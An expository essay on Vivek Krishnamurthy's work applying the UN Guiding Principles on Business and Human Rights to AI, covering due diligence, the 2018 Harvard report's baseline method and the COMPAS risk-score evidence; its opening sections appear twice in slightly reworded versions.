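# Vivek Krishnamurthy on human rights due diligence for AI and technology companies

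## Krishnamurthy's work and the UN principles it applies

Vivek Krishnamurthy is an associate professor of law at the University of Colorado who studies how international human rights standards apply to technology companies. Much of that work concerns human rights due diligence, a company's continuing process of finding, preventing, reducing and accounting for the harm it may do to people's rights. Such due diligence is based on the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), or UN Guiding Principles. Krishnamurthy and four co-authors applied those principles to AI in the report *Artificial Intelligence & Human Rights* (Raso, Hilligoss and colleagues, 2018). In 2022 he applied them to cloud computing in an article of his own.

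### Career and range of work

Krishnamurthy came to the subject through legal practice. He has degrees from Toronto, Oxford and Yale, and clerked for a year at the Supreme Court of Canada. From 2010 to 2014, according to his CV, he was an associate at the law firm Foley Hoag, in its international litigation and its business and human rights practices. He then taught at Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic, where students do supervised legal work for real clients, and worked at Foley Hoag again, as counsel, in 2018 and 2019. He next moved to the University of Ottawa, where he directed an internet policy clinic. In 2023 he moved to Colorado, where he directs the Samuelson-Glushko Technology Law & Policy Clinic.

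The clinical projects often deal with the everyday business of technology firms. One involved advising a law enforcement start-up on designing predictive software that respects privacy. Another produced a framework for assessing the member companies of the Global Network Initiative, which sets and checks commitments on free expression and privacy. His publications range more widely, covering police requests for data stored abroad, online speech rules, vaccine passports and quantum technology.

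The 2018 report is joint work, and Krishnamurthy puts his share at 30%, so its arguments are not his alone. It is also old by the standards of the field. His CV, which runs to about 2023, lists a second co-written report from 2018, on risk assessment tools, and two book chapters on AI and human rights from 2021. The Berkman Klein Center, the Harvard internet research center that published the 2018 report, lists two pieces by him from 2026. One, in the *Yale Law Journal*, is about states' power to block internet traffic that merely passes through their territory, and the other is about how quantum sensors affect privacy law. Neither is about due diligence for AI models. Applying the earlier arguments to current models therefore usually means extending them beyond the systems he and his co-authors were considering.

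### What the UN Guiding Principles ask of a company

Human rights law began as a set of promises by states. Its core is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 and two treaties of 1966, one on civil and political rights and one on economic, social and cultural rights. States must honor the first treaty in full once they ratify it, while the second requires them to realize its rights progressively, as their resources allow. Such treaties generally put no direct legal obligations on companies, as the United Nations acknowledged in a 2012 guide to interpreting the UN Guiding Principles, yet companies can harm what the treaties protect. John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist serving as the UN Secretary-General's special representative, drafted the Guiding Principles to address that gap, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011.

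The 31 principles fall under three "pillars". States have a duty to protect people against abuse by third parties, including companies. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights by avoiding harm to those rights and addressing any harm in which they are involved. People whose rights a company has harmed should have access to remedy, which means both redress (such as compensation, correction or an apology) and the procedures for getting it. States must ensure that effective remedies exist, although companies have a part in providing them.

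The word "responsibility" was a careful choice, because the United Nations text creates no new obligations in international law. Its commentary describes the responsibility to respect as "a global standard of expected conduct", separate from legal liability, which depends mostly on national law. Raso and colleagues go further, writing that companies have come to be viewed as having responsibilities of their own under international law, though they add that the principles lack the force of law. A company that ignores the principles may lose customers, investors or a public contract, and it may also have broken a national statute, but ignoring the principles is not in itself unlawful.

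Although the principles have limited force, they apply to every company, whatever its size. They cover, at a minimum, every right in the Declaration and the two treaties, along with basic labor rights. A company cannot decide in advance to consider only the rights that seem relevant to its business. For example, according to the United Nations guide, a company that obstructs evidence or interferes with witnesses harms the right to a fair trial. The guide defines an adverse impact as one that removes or reduces someone's ability to enjoy a human right. A factory that pollutes a village's drinking water has had such an impact whether or not it broke a local pollution rule.

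Principle 15 lists what a company needs: a policy commitment, a due diligence process, and a way to remedy harm it causes or contributes to. The policy commitment is a public statement, approved at the top of the company, of what it expects from its staff and business partners. The company should also build the commitment into its working procedures, including employees' financial incentives, because a sales team paid only by volume has little reason to turn away a dangerous customer.

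Principles 17 to 21 then lay out due diligence as a cycle:

- **Assess** (Principle 18). The company works out which people its activities or business relationships might harm, and how. It draws on human rights expertise and consults the people who may be affected, or credible independent experts where it cannot reach them.
- **Act** (Principle 19). It gives someone the authority and budget to respond to the findings, and then responds.
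- **Track** (Principle 20). It checks whether the response worked, using indicators and feedback from outside as well as inside.
- **Communicate** (Principle 21). It tells outsiders enough for them to judge whether the response was adequate. Where severe harm is a risk, it reports formally.

The first step includes human rights impact assessments, which study how one product, project or sector affects people's rights. The cycle looks for risks to other people, and the company repeats it before a launch, before major changes and at intervals afterwards. By contrast, the due diligence a company does before buying a competitor looks for risks to the buyer and ends when the deal closes. Severity counts for more than probability, and the UN text defines it by how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches and whether it can be undone. A small chance of wrongful imprisonment can therefore outrank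 a near-certain nuisance. Due diligence done well may help a company in court, but the commentary warns companies not to assume that it will clear them of liability.

### Causing, contributing and being linked

How much a company must do about a harm depends on the company's connection to that harm. Principle 13 distinguishes between harm a company causes, harm it contributes to, and harm it has not contributed to but that a business relationship links directly to its operations, products or services. Ruggie (2016), in a letter written five years after the principles appeared, stressed that each situation carries a different responsibility.

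An invented company that makes software for ranking job applicants can show all of them.

| Connection | What happens | What the company should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | The company hires its own staff with the software, which marks down applicants from an ethnic minority. | Stop the harm and provide remedy. |
| Contribute | A customer asks for a filter that rejects applicants from districts where the minority lives. The company builds it and the customer uses it. | Stop its own part, use its leverage to reduce whatever harm remains, and provide or cooperate in remedy. |
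| Directly linked | Another customer, in breach of its contract and without the company's help, searches the stored applications for signs of union activity and rejects those people. | Use its leverage, or try to gain some. If that fails, consider ending the relationship. The principles do not require it to provide remedy. |

Leverage is a company's ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is causing harm. The software maker may have a lot of leverage over a small customer that depends on its product and very little over a government ministry. If the company is only linked to the harm, the right response depends on its leverage, how severe the abuse is, how much it needs the customer, and whether ending the relationship would itself hurt people.

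The boundaries are less firm than they look in a table. A company's "activities" in Principle 13 include its omissions. If the software maker learned about the union searches and went on supplying the customer as before, a critic could fairly argue that it had begun to contribute to the harm and so had a duty to help remedy it. Much of Krishnamurthy's article on cloud computing is about where that boundary lies for companies that rent out computing power.

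### Human rights law and AI ethics

In 2018 most public discussion of AI's social effects was about ethics. Raso and colleagues cite the engineers' association IEEE, whose guidelines called for technology "aligned with our defined values and ethical principles", and strategy papers from France and India that each ran to more than 100 pages and barely mentioned human rights. They wanted the discussion to include human rights for three reasons. States have already agreed on human rights norms. Those norms give engineers, officials and campaigners a shared language. A global infrastructure also exists to support them, including courts that apply the treaties to particular cases and UN committees that issue authoritative interpretations. Companies had the further advantage that the UN Guiding Principles were already in place, so AI was arriving after governments had settled what they expected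 of business. By contrast, Britain had industrialized for most of a century before Parliament began to deal with the consequences, and comprehensive car safety laws came only in the 1960s.

The first reason has solid support, at least on paper, because more than 150 states had ratified each of the two treaties by 2012. The third has grown stronger since then. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), written by a UN expert group, sets out how the principles apply to states and companies that buy and use AI without developing it. No comparable body exists to interpret a company's ethics code. But these institutions were built to hold states to account, and in the Global Solutions Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence Needs an Ethics Framework* (2019), the policy researcher Daniel Munro doubted that human rights, which have often failed to bind governments,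 would bind companies any better.

A more basic objection is that an act can be wrong without violating anyone's rights. The education writer Stephen Downes gives the example of lying, which he says is wrong even though we have no right to be told the truth. His example comes in a summary of a post by the philosopher Cansu Canca, but it is not in the version the United Nations University published, and Canca's main argument is different. The better published source is Munro, who applies the objection to inequality. He argues that human rights secure property and basic needs but give little guidance on how much inequality a society should accept. An AI system could concentrate wealth and power without violating any specific right, and people could still have good reason not to want it.

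This objection is correct, but it refutes only the claim that an AI system is acceptable so long as it violates no rights, which Krishnamurthy and his co-authors did not make. He, Hilligoss and Raso followed the report with a post on Medium in October 2018, an outline of which survives in the Berkman Klein Center's *It's not enough for AI to be "ethical"*. In the rest of the title, they say that AI must "also" be rights-respecting. They ask for human rights to have "pride of place among the navigational aids" for AI, which implies that there are other aids. On inequality, Raso and colleagues had already taken most of Munro's position a year earlier, in the 2018 report. They hold that only democratic government has the legitimacy to decide what distribution of benefits and burdens is fair.

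So the objection doesn't defeat their claim, but it does limit it in a way that matters in practice. For example, a company could carry out an exemplary human rights impact assessment of a companion chatbot that tells lonely users it misses them, and quite possibly find nothing to fix. Anyone who thinks the company should fix the chatbot anyway needs some other standard.

Canca's own argument is stronger because it concerns cases in which rights are plainly at stake. Canca (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, takes the report's example of diagnostic AI, which may serve patients' right to life while its heavy use of medical records erodes their privacy. An ethical theory is needed only if engineers cannot protect both rights. In that case, she argues, the Universal Declaration has no rule for choosing between them, whereas a utilitarian would minimize overall harm and a Kantian would ask what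 consent and respect for persons require. She adds, fairly, that the Harvard report shows such conflicts without resolving them.

Canca's argument succeeds against the Declaration alone, but Raso and colleagues had in mind a larger body of law that starts with the Declaration. Courts have been deciding conflicts of this kind for decades, typically by asking whether an interference with a right has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and goes no further than that aim requires. The Carnegie Council's *Human Rights Should be at the Heart of AI and Technology Governance* similarly criticizes AI ethicists for often treating fairness as a new problem, although judges have interpreted the idea in concrete cases. Canca anticipates part of this reply. She says the next step beyond the Declaration is national laws, each with its own interpretation. The real difficulty for the 2018 argument, it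 seems to me, is that the norms everyone has agreed on decide few hard cases, and there is less agreement on the rulings that do.

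## Krishnamurthy's work and the UN principles it applies

Vivek Krishnamurthy is an associate professor of law at the University of Colorado who studies how international human rights standards apply to technology companies. Much of his work concerns human rights due diligence, a company's continuing process of finding, preventing, reducing and accounting for the harm it may do to people's rights. This process is based on the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), or UN Guiding Principles. *Artificial Intelligence & Human Rights* (Raso, Hilligoss and colleagues, 2018), a report Krishnamurthy wrote with four others, applies those principles to AI. In 2022, he applied them to cloud computing in his own article.

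### Career and range of work

Krishnamurthy came to the subject through legal practice. He has degrees from Toronto, Oxford and Yale, and clerked for a year at the Supreme Court of Canada. From 2010 to 2014, according to his CV, he was an associate at the law firm Foley Hoag, in its international litigation and its business and human rights practices. He next taught at Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic, where students do supervised legal work for clients, before working at Foley Hoag again, as counsel, in 2018 and 2019. He then moved to the University of Ottawa, where he directed an internet policy clinic, and in 2023 to Colorado, where he directs the Samuelson-Glushko Technology Law & Policy Clinic.

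His clinical projects often dealt with the everyday work of technology firms. In one, the clinic advised a law enforcement start-up on designing predictive software that respects privacy. In another, it developed a framework for assessing the member companies of the Global Network Initiative, which sets and checks commitments on free expression and privacy. His publications are broader, covering police requests for data stored abroad, online speech rules, vaccine passports and quantum technology.

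Krishnamurthy co-wrote the 2018 report and puts his own share of the work at 30%. The report is old for this field. His CV, which runs to about 2023, lists a second co-written report from 2018, on risk assessment tools, and two book chapters on AI and human rights from 2021. The Berkman Klein Center, the Harvard internet research center that published the 2018 report, lists two pieces by him from 2026. One, in the *Yale Law Journal*, is about states' power to block internet traffic that only passes through their territory, and the other is about how quantum sensors affect privacy law. Neither is about due diligence for AI models. Applying the earlier arguments to current models therefore usually means extending them to systems that he and his co-authors weren't considering.

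### What the UN Guiding Principles ask of a company

Human rights law developed as a set of commitments by states. Its core is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 and two treaties of 1966, one on civil and political rights and one on economic, social and cultural rights. The first treaty binds a state in full on ratification, while the second obliges states to realize its rights progressively, as their resources allow. In a 2012 guide to interpreting the UN Guiding Principles, the United Nations acknowledged that such treaties generally put no direct legal obligations on companies. But companies can harm the rights that the treaties protect. John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist serving as the UN Secretary-General's special representative, drafted the principles to address this gap, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in June 2011.

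The 31 principles fall into three "pillars". First, states have a duty to protect people against human rights abuse by third parties, including companies. Second, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, which means avoiding harm to them and addressing any harm in which they are involved. Third, people whose rights a company has harmed should have access to remedy, which means both the redress itself (such as compensation, correction or an apology) and the procedures for getting it. States have a duty to ensure that effective remedies exist, although companies have a part in providing them.

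The United Nations text creates no new obligations in international law. Its commentary describes companies' responsibility to respect human rights as "a global standard of expected conduct", separate from legal liability, which depends mostly on national law. Raso and colleagues go further, writing that observers have come to see companies as having responsibilities of their own under international law, though they add that the principles lack the force of law. A company that ignores the principles may lose customers, investors or a public contract, and it may also have broken a national statute, but no court will fine it for breaching the principles themselves.

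The principles apply to every company, whatever its size, and cover at least every right in the Declaration and the two treaties, along with basic labor rights. A company cannot limit the list in advance to the rights that seem relevant to its business. According to the United Nations guide, a company can harm even the right to a fair trial by obstructing evidence or interfering with witnesses. The guide defines an adverse impact as one that removes or reduces someone's ability to enjoy a human right. A factory that pollutes a village's drinking water has had such an impact whether or not it broke a local pollution rule.

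Under Principle 15, a company needs a policy commitment, a due diligence process, and a way of putting right the harm it causes or contributes to. The policy commitment is a public statement, approved at the top of the company, of what the company expects from its staff and business partners. The company should also build the commitment into its working procedures, including employees' financial incentives, since a sales team paid only by volume has little reason to turn away a dangerous customer.

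Principles 17 to 21 lay out due diligence as a cycle. The company first identifies which people its activities or business relationships might harm, and how (Principle 18). It draws on human rights expertise and consults the people concerned, or credible independent experts if it cannot reach them. It then responds to the findings, giving someone the authority and budget to do so (Principle 19). Afterwards it checks whether the response worked, using feedback from inside and outside the company (Principle 20), and discloses enough for outsiders to judge whether the response was adequate (Principle 21). It should report formally if there is a risk of severe harm.

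Human rights due diligence should begin with a human rights impact assessment, a study of how one product, project or sector affects people's rights. Due diligence of this kind covers risks to people outside the company, and the company repeats it before a launch, before major changes and at intervals afterwards. By contrast, the due diligence a company does before buying a competitor covers risks to the buyer and ends when the deal closes. In human rights due diligence, severity also matters more than probability, and it depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches and whether anyone can undo it. A small chance of wrongful imprisonment can therefore take priority over a near-certain nuisance. Due diligence done well may help a company in court, but according to the United Nations commentary, companies should not assume that it will clear them of liability.

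### Causing, contributing and being linked

How much a company must do about a harm depends on how the company is connected to that harm. Principle 13 distinguishes between harm a company causes, harm it contributes to, and harm it has not contributed to but that a business relationship links directly to its operations, products or services. Ruggie (2016) stressed in a letter that a company's responsibility is different in each situation.

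Take an invented company that makes software for ranking job applicants.

| Connection | What happens | What the company should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | The company hires its own staff with the software, which marks down applicants from an ethnic minority. | Stop the harm and provide remedy. |
| Contribute | A customer asks for a filter that rejects applicants from districts where the minority lives. The company builds it and the customer uses it. | Stop its own part, use its leverage to reduce whatever harm remains, and provide or cooperate in remedy. |
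| Directly linked | Another customer, in breach of its contract and without the company's help, searches the stored applications for signs of union activity and rejects those people. | Use its leverage, or try to gain some. If that fails, consider ending the relationship. The principles do not require it to provide remedy. |

Leverage is a company's ability to change the wrongful practices of the party doing the harm. The software maker may have a lot of leverage over a small customer that depends on its product, and very little over a government ministry. If the company is only linked to the harm, the right response depends on its leverage, how severe the abuse is, how much it needs the customer, and whether ending the relationship would hurt people.

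The boundaries are less firm than they look in a table. Under Principle 13, a company's "activities" include its omissions. If the software maker learned about the union searches and kept supplying the customer as before, a critic could fairly argue that it had begun to contribute to the harm and so had a responsibility to help remedy it. Krishnamurthy's article on cloud computing addresses the same question for companies that rent out computing power.

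### Human rights law and AI ethics

In 2018 most public discussion of AI's social effects was about ethics. Raso and colleagues cite the engineers' association IEEE, whose guidelines called for technology "aligned with our defined values and ethical principles", and strategy papers from France and India that ran to more than 100 pages each and barely mentioned human rights. They wanted to expand the discussion to include human rights, which, they argued, supply norms that states have already agreed on and give engineers, officials and campaigners a shared language. Human rights also have a global infrastructure, including courts that apply the treaties to particular cases and UN committees that interpret them. Another advantage was that governments had already endorsed a standard for companies, the UN Guiding Principles, when AI was arriving. Britain, by comparison, began to industrialize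 in the 18th century, but Parliament started to deal with the consequences only in the middle of the 19th.

The agreement exists at least on paper, because by 2012 more than 150 states had ratified each of the two treaties. The case for relying on existing institutions has grown stronger since the report appeared. In *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), a UN expert group set out how the principles apply to states and companies that buy and use AI without developing it. A company's own ethics code usually has no outside body to interpret it. But states built these institutions mainly to restrain one another. In the Global Solutions Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence Needs an Ethics Framework* (2019), the policy researcher Daniel Munro doubted that human rights, which have often failed to bind governments, would bind companies any better.

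A more basic objection is that an act can be wrong without violating anyone's rights. The education writer Stephen Downes argues that it is wrong for people to lie to us even though we have no right to the truth from them. He makes this point while summarizing a post by the philosopher Cansu Canca, but the example is not in the post as the United Nations University published it, and Canca's main argument is different. Munro is the better published source for the objection, which he applies to inequality. He argues that human rights cover property and basic needs but largely leave open how much inequality a society should accept. An AI system could concentrate wealth and power without violating any specific right, and people could still have good reason not to want it.

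This objection is correct and would defeat the claim that an AI system is acceptable so long as it violates no rights, but Krishnamurthy and his co-authors did not make that claim. The Berkman Klein Center's *It's not enough for AI to be "ethical"* introduces a post that he, Hilligoss and Raso wrote for Medium in October 2018. The rest of the title adds that AI must "also" be rights-respecting, and the three ask for human rights to have "pride of place among the navigational aids" for AI, which implies that there are other aids. In the 2018 report, Raso and colleagues had already accepted most of Munro's point about inequality, a year before Munro made it. They hold that only democratic government has the legitimacy to decide what distribution of benefits and burdens is fair.

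So the objection doesn't defeat their claim, but it does limit it in practice. For example, a company whose companion chatbot tells lonely users that it misses them could carry out an exemplary human rights impact assessment and quite possibly find nothing to fix. Anyone who thinks the company should change the chatbot anyway needs some other standard.

Canca's own argument (2019), in *AI & Global Governance*, goes deeper because it concerns cases in which rights are plainly at stake. She is responding to the Harvard report and a blog post based on it, evidently the Medium one. She takes the report's example of diagnostic AI, which may serve patients' right to life but erode their privacy because it needs medical records. No ethical theory is needed if engineers can protect both rights. If they cannot, she argues, the Universal Declaration has no rule for choosing between them, whereas a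 utilitarian would minimize overall harm and a Kantian would ask what consent and respect for persons require. She adds, fairly, that the Harvard report shows such conflicts without resolving them.

This argument succeeds against the Declaration alone, but the Declaration is only the start of the law that Raso and colleagues had in mind. Courts have spent decades on conflicts of this kind, typically by asking whether an interference with a right has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and goes no further than that aim requires. The Carnegie Council's *Human Rights Should be at the Heart of AI and Technology Governance* makes a similar complaint about debates over fairness, which AI ethicists often treat as a new problem although judges have interpreted the idea in concrete cases. Canca anticipates part of this reply when she writes that the next step beyond the Declaration is national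 laws, each with its own interpretation. This is probably the hardest point for the 2018 argument to answer, because the norms that everyone has agreed on decide few hard cases and there is less agreement about the rulings that do decide them.

Ethics has the same problem, but in the choice of a moral theory. Canca's rule for the trade-off is well defined only once someone has picked a theory, and a company and its critics may pick different ones. The policy institute Chatham House treats ethics and human rights law as complementary, with neither able to replace the other.

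The UN Guiding Principles narrow the choice for the maker of the diagnostic tool. Under the UN commentary, a company's efforts to promote human rights do not offset a failure to respect them. If the same reasoning holds when one product causes both the benefit and the harm, the company cannot use the lives it saves to excuse the loss of privacy. It has to reduce the intrusion as far as it can, starting with the most severe harms if it cannot address them all at once. But the Declaration forbids only "arbitrary" interference with privacy. To decide whether the remaining intrusion is arbitrary, the company's assessors will have to debate whether it is proportionate, partly in moral terms.

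## Assessing what an AI product does to human rights

Before a company can address the harm its AI product does, it has to distinguish that harm from harm that was already happening. Courts jailed people unfairly and banks turned away good borrowers long before either used AI. In their 2018 report, Filippo Raso, Hannah Hilligoss, Krishnamurthy, Christopher Bavitz and Levin Kim propose a method for doing this and apply it to six uses of AI. The Canadian government sponsored the report, but the views in it are their own.

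### The two-step method

The assessor first establishes a baseline of how a field such as criminal justice or lending affected people's rights, for better and worse, before it used AI. The baseline includes how well existing laws and complaint procedures dealt with the harm. The assessor then works out what AI changes. Raso and colleagues call the effect of AI positive if the field's human rights record improves, even if the field still harms people, and negative if the record gets worse. The effect depends largely on whether the old safeguards still work. Americans, for example, have a right to see their credit reports and have errors investigated, but in 2018 no US law gave similar recourse to someone denied a loan because of wrong data among the thousands of variables in a lender's algorithm.

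The baseline for assessing an AI system can be an earlier computerized system. In their lending case, Raso and colleagues compare AI with the credit scores that most American lenders already used. Before those scores existed, lenders relied on personal impressions and references. A new system could look fair compared with that older practice but unfair compared with the scores, so assessors should state which baseline they are using.

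The report traces AI's effects on rights to at least three sources. One is training data, since a system that learns from biased decisions will reproduce the bias and may make it worse. Another is design, which includes people's choices about what the system should optimize and which variables it should use. The lender ZestFinance, for instance, sorted the time applicants spent reading its terms and conditions into a few categories, and someone had to decide where each category began. A company can examine both data and design in a human rights impact assessment before launch.

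The remaining source is the system's complex interactions with its surroundings, which appear only once it is in use and may go undetected even then. In 2009 American Express cut a Black businessman's credit limit because other customers who used the same shops had poor repayment histories. People who hear of such cases may start to avoid certain shops or friends, and inspecting the algorithm would not reveal that.

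### Risk scores in criminal courts

The report's first case is software that estimates whether a defendant will commit another offense. Courts use such scores in deciding on bail, sentences and parole. In the 1920s, statisticians began looking for factors that predict reoffending. Their work led to questionnaires filled in by staff with little statistical training, so two people could score the same defendant differently. Raso and colleagues could not tell whether these older tools had helped or harmed defendants' liberty overall, which leaves the baseline for assessing AI uncertain. The tools may have improved on judges' almost unlimited discretion, but they also misclassified some people as dangerous.

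The main evidence of harm concerns COMPAS, a commercial product that the report describes as the most widely used algorithmic tool of its kind in the United States. According to Raso and colleagues, COMPAS classified as high risk 45% of the Black and 23% of the white "convicts" who did not go on to reoffend, although its accuracy was similar for both groups, at 63% and 59%. The figures come from a 2016 investigation by a news organization, which explained its methods in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked which defendants the police arrested for a new offense within two years. These are the counts, with some of the percentages worked out from them:

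| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffended within two years | 1,901 of 3,696 (51%) | 966 of 2,454 (39%) |
| Scored medium or high, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Reoffended, among those who scored medium or high | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |
| Correct predictions overall | 2,359 of 3,696 (64%) | 1,644 of 2,454 (67%) |

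The 45% and 23% are right, but they describe defendants awaiting trial, not convicts, and they combine medium and high scores. When ProPublica counted only high scores, the disparity grew, and Black defendants were three times as likely as white ones to get a wrong high-risk rating. The 63% and 59% are the shares of higher-scored people who reoffended, not accuracy rates in the usual sense, and both are somewhat too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) traces this to how ProPublica built its dataset, which included too many reoffenders. Correcting the error lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% but has little effect on the 45% and 23%.

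Equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, rejected the charge of bias. Its *Response to ProPublica* objects that the reporters' statistics ignore the different rates at which Black and white defendants reoffend. When those rates differ, a tool can be equally reliable in both groups by two sensible measures and unequal by another. Suppose a tool flags 60% of future reoffenders in each of two groups, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In a group of 1,000 where 500 reoffend, the tool flags 300 of them and 200 other people, so it wrongly flags 40% of those who don't reoffend. If only 400 of the 1,000 reoffend, it flags 240 of them and 160 others, so it wrongly flags 27% of those who don't.

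Equivant has a point about the arithmetic, and Raso and colleagues accept that an algorithm may be unable to satisfy every definition of fairness at once. But the reoffending rates are based on arrests, and police watch minority communities more closely. Whatever the arithmetic, a person who would not have reoffended can still be wrongly rated high-risk. The Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond The Algorithm* (2019), summarizing ProPublica's findings, explains that such a rating can lead to high bail, detention before trial or a longer sentence.

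The evidence of benefit comes from a study of bail decisions in New York City. Raso and colleagues summarize it as showing that machine learning could cut the number of people held before trial by 40% with no rise in crime, or cut crime by 25% with the same number held. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) gives these figures as upper limits, 41.9% and 24.7%, from a simulation. No court had used the model. The researchers could see only how released defendants behaved, so they had to estimate what the others would have done.

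"Crime" is also an imprecise word for what the model predicted. According to *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the Bureau of Justice Assistance's digest of the study, the model predicted failure to appear in court, the only legal basis for such decisions in the city's non-felony cases. Kleinberg and colleagues did find reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, but the headline figure is about missed court dates.

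Neither study is enough by the report's own method. The New York researchers had a baseline, the decisions judges actually made, but no working system to compare with it. ProPublica examined a working system but didn't compare it with what Broward County's judges would have done unaided. Its figures show that COMPAS made unequal errors, but not that COMPAS made the courts more unequal. Judges may be no better. The economist Ashesh Rambachan later estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Judges also often override algorithmic advice, so the effect on defendants depends on how courts use a score as well as how well it predicts.

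Raso and colleagues draw mixed conclusions about risk scores. The scores could protect the liberty of low-risk defendants, who would spend less time in jail if the tools predict better than people do, but they could also lead courts to wrongly jail more people from minority groups. The researchers leave the effect on equality undecided, because the training data are biased but fewer Black and Hispanic people were in jail in the New York simulation. They expect harm to the right to a fair hearing, since a defendant can hardly challenge a formula that its owner keeps secret. Their conclusions are also mixed for the other five cases, which cover credit scoring, medical diagnosis, content moderation, hiring and essay grading. They find likely gains in health, education and access to credit, but repeated losses of privacy.

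### When the starting point is bad

Because the method measures change, it favors any product that enters a bad system. Suppose that judges in a city wrongly detain 200 people a year, half of them Black and half white, and that a new tool reduces the total to 160, of whom 120 are Black. Although the total has fallen, 20 more Black defendants are wrongly detained each year. Raso and colleagues would notice this because they look at how effects differ between groups. But even if wrongful detentions fell in both groups, the people still wrongly detained could include some whom a judge would have released without the tool.

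The UN Guiding Principles do not let good effects offset harm, so the company has to address the wrongful detentions even if the average defendant is better off. The baseline is most useful to the court, which has to decide whether to adopt the tool. The company's responsibility is wider than the change the tool makes, and arguably extends to people the tool helped to detain wrongly but a judge would have detained without it.

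The report does not contradict this, and it urges companies to find and reduce adverse effects whether or not the benefits outweigh them. The weakness is the single verdict of "positive", which a vendor could quote without the rest. A better assessment would list gains and losses separately for each right and each group, and would not let the company count gains against losses when it decides which losses to fix.

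Dropping the baseline would be a mistake, though, because a company that counted only its tool's errors might withdraw a product that was keeping hundreds of people out of jail. Adding a comparison with the best available alternative would be better. If the danger is that defendants will miss their court dates, text-message reminders might prevent many of the absences without a risk score, which would make it harder to justify detaining people because of their scores. The New York figures also show that a tool's effects depend heavily on policy. A city could use the same model to release 40% of its detainees or to keep as many people in jail as before, and a vendor assessing the model before a sale may not know which the city will choose.

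### Desk research and consultation

Raso and colleagues relied on desk research and drew "reasonable inferences" about AI's likely effects, because the technology was new and companies kept the details of their systems secret. They compare the result to a sectoral impact assessment, which covers a whole field without examining any one company's product closely. They admit that their choice of which rights to discuss was subjective. Although they consider privacy the right that AI affects most, they mostly left it out of the case studies because they wanted to take the debate beyond it.

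A company assessing its own product needs to do more than a survey of six fields does. In Harvard Law School's *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence on human rights*, Krishnamurthy said he hoped companies would use the human rights framework when deploying their systems. Under the UN principles, those companies should consult the people they may affect. Raso and colleagues checked their method with people from the technology and human rights communities, who can point out a missing right or a weak inference. Defendants scored by a risk assessment tool could tell an assessor things that a study of error rates is unlikely to show, such as whether anyone had explained the score or corrected a wrong answer on the questionnaire, and how much pay they had lost during a week in jail.

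Consultation is difficult when a product has a very large number of users. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *How Tech Companies Can Engage Their Users In Human Rights Issues* notes that Google and Facebook have billions of users, any of whom could be at risk just by using the product. A company cannot interview them all, so it has to look for the groups likely to suffer most. ECNL and Data & Society's *Recommendations for Assessing AI Impacts to Human Rights* calls for marginalized communities to help decide whether and when to deploy AI. They cannot take part in that decision if the company interviews them only after it has signed the contract.

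For some years there was no settled way to assess what an AI product does to human rights. Nonnecke and Dawson (2022), in *Human rights impact assessments for AI*, complained that the proper scope, methods and best practices for assessing AI were unclear. The National Academies' *Issues at the Intersection of Engineering and Human Rights* (2025), the proceedings of an American symposium, outlines a procedure closer to the UN principles than the 2018 method was. The assessor starts with a list of possible harms to rights and narrows it down through background research and interviews with product teams, outside experts and affected people. The assessor then rates how severe each remaining risk is and decides what the company should do about it.

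The severity rating is the bigger improvement. Raso and colleagues rate the effect on each right as positive, negative or undecided, which does not help a company decide where to start. In the COMPAS case, wrongful detention and the loss of privacy would both count as negative, although most people would want the company to address the detention first. The 2018 baseline would fit easily into the newer procedure as part of the background research.

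### Small companies that do not know of the responsibility

Raso and colleagues name low awareness of due diligence methods among small, early-stage companies as an obstacle to due diligence, and a particularly serious one in AI because a small firm's product can spread so fast. The digital rights network APC similarly argues for building human rights into even tiny start-ups, because they can quickly become multinationals and the changes would then be expensive.

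Krishnamurthy had already tried to reach such companies. In 2016 Ritvo, Krishnamurthy and Altschuller wrote *Managing Users’ Rights Responsibly*, a guide for founders, on behalf of Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic and the law firm Foley Hoag. They appeal mainly to self-interest, arguing that respecting users' privacy and free expression attracts customers and investors, while one misstep can put a small company out of business. Their advice covers requests to remove content, government demands for user data, and privacy and security under US law. A founder who followed it would know what a valid search warrant looks like, collect only the data the product needed, and decide in advance how long to keep it.

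The guide covers human rights due diligence in much less detail. One item in a checklist about law enforcement requests is to carry it out before offering new services or entering a new country, but the checklist does not explain how. The focus on users is also a poor fit for much of AI. The user of COMPAS is a court, and the person at risk is a defendant who never chose the product and cannot switch to another. The commercial argument for respecting rights is weakest in such cases, because the people the product harms are not its paying customers.

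It is hard to know how many founders the guide reached. Two years later, when Global Partners Digital (2018) introduced its own guide for small technology firms in South Africa, it wrote that many businesses remained "in the dark" about the advantages of respecting privacy and free expression. Raso and colleagues reached much the same view of AI start-ups that year and suggested that governments help them build the necessary skills.

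### Effects that developers cannot foresee

A company that knows about its responsibility may still be unable to predict its product's effects. Raso and colleagues point out that some AI systems are "empty vessels" that customers fill with their own data, so a developer may be too far from the people affected to judge what will happen to them. The developer of a machine learning system may also not understand its output. The claim that a company can assess training data before launch doesn't always hold, because the company selling the system may never see the data.

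Even a finished product's effect on human rights depends partly on the customer's choices. The vendor of COMPAS offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women with a high-risk score reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same score. A judge who treated the two scores alike would have overestimated the danger from women. Inspecting the software alone would not have revealed that the county wasn't using the better test.

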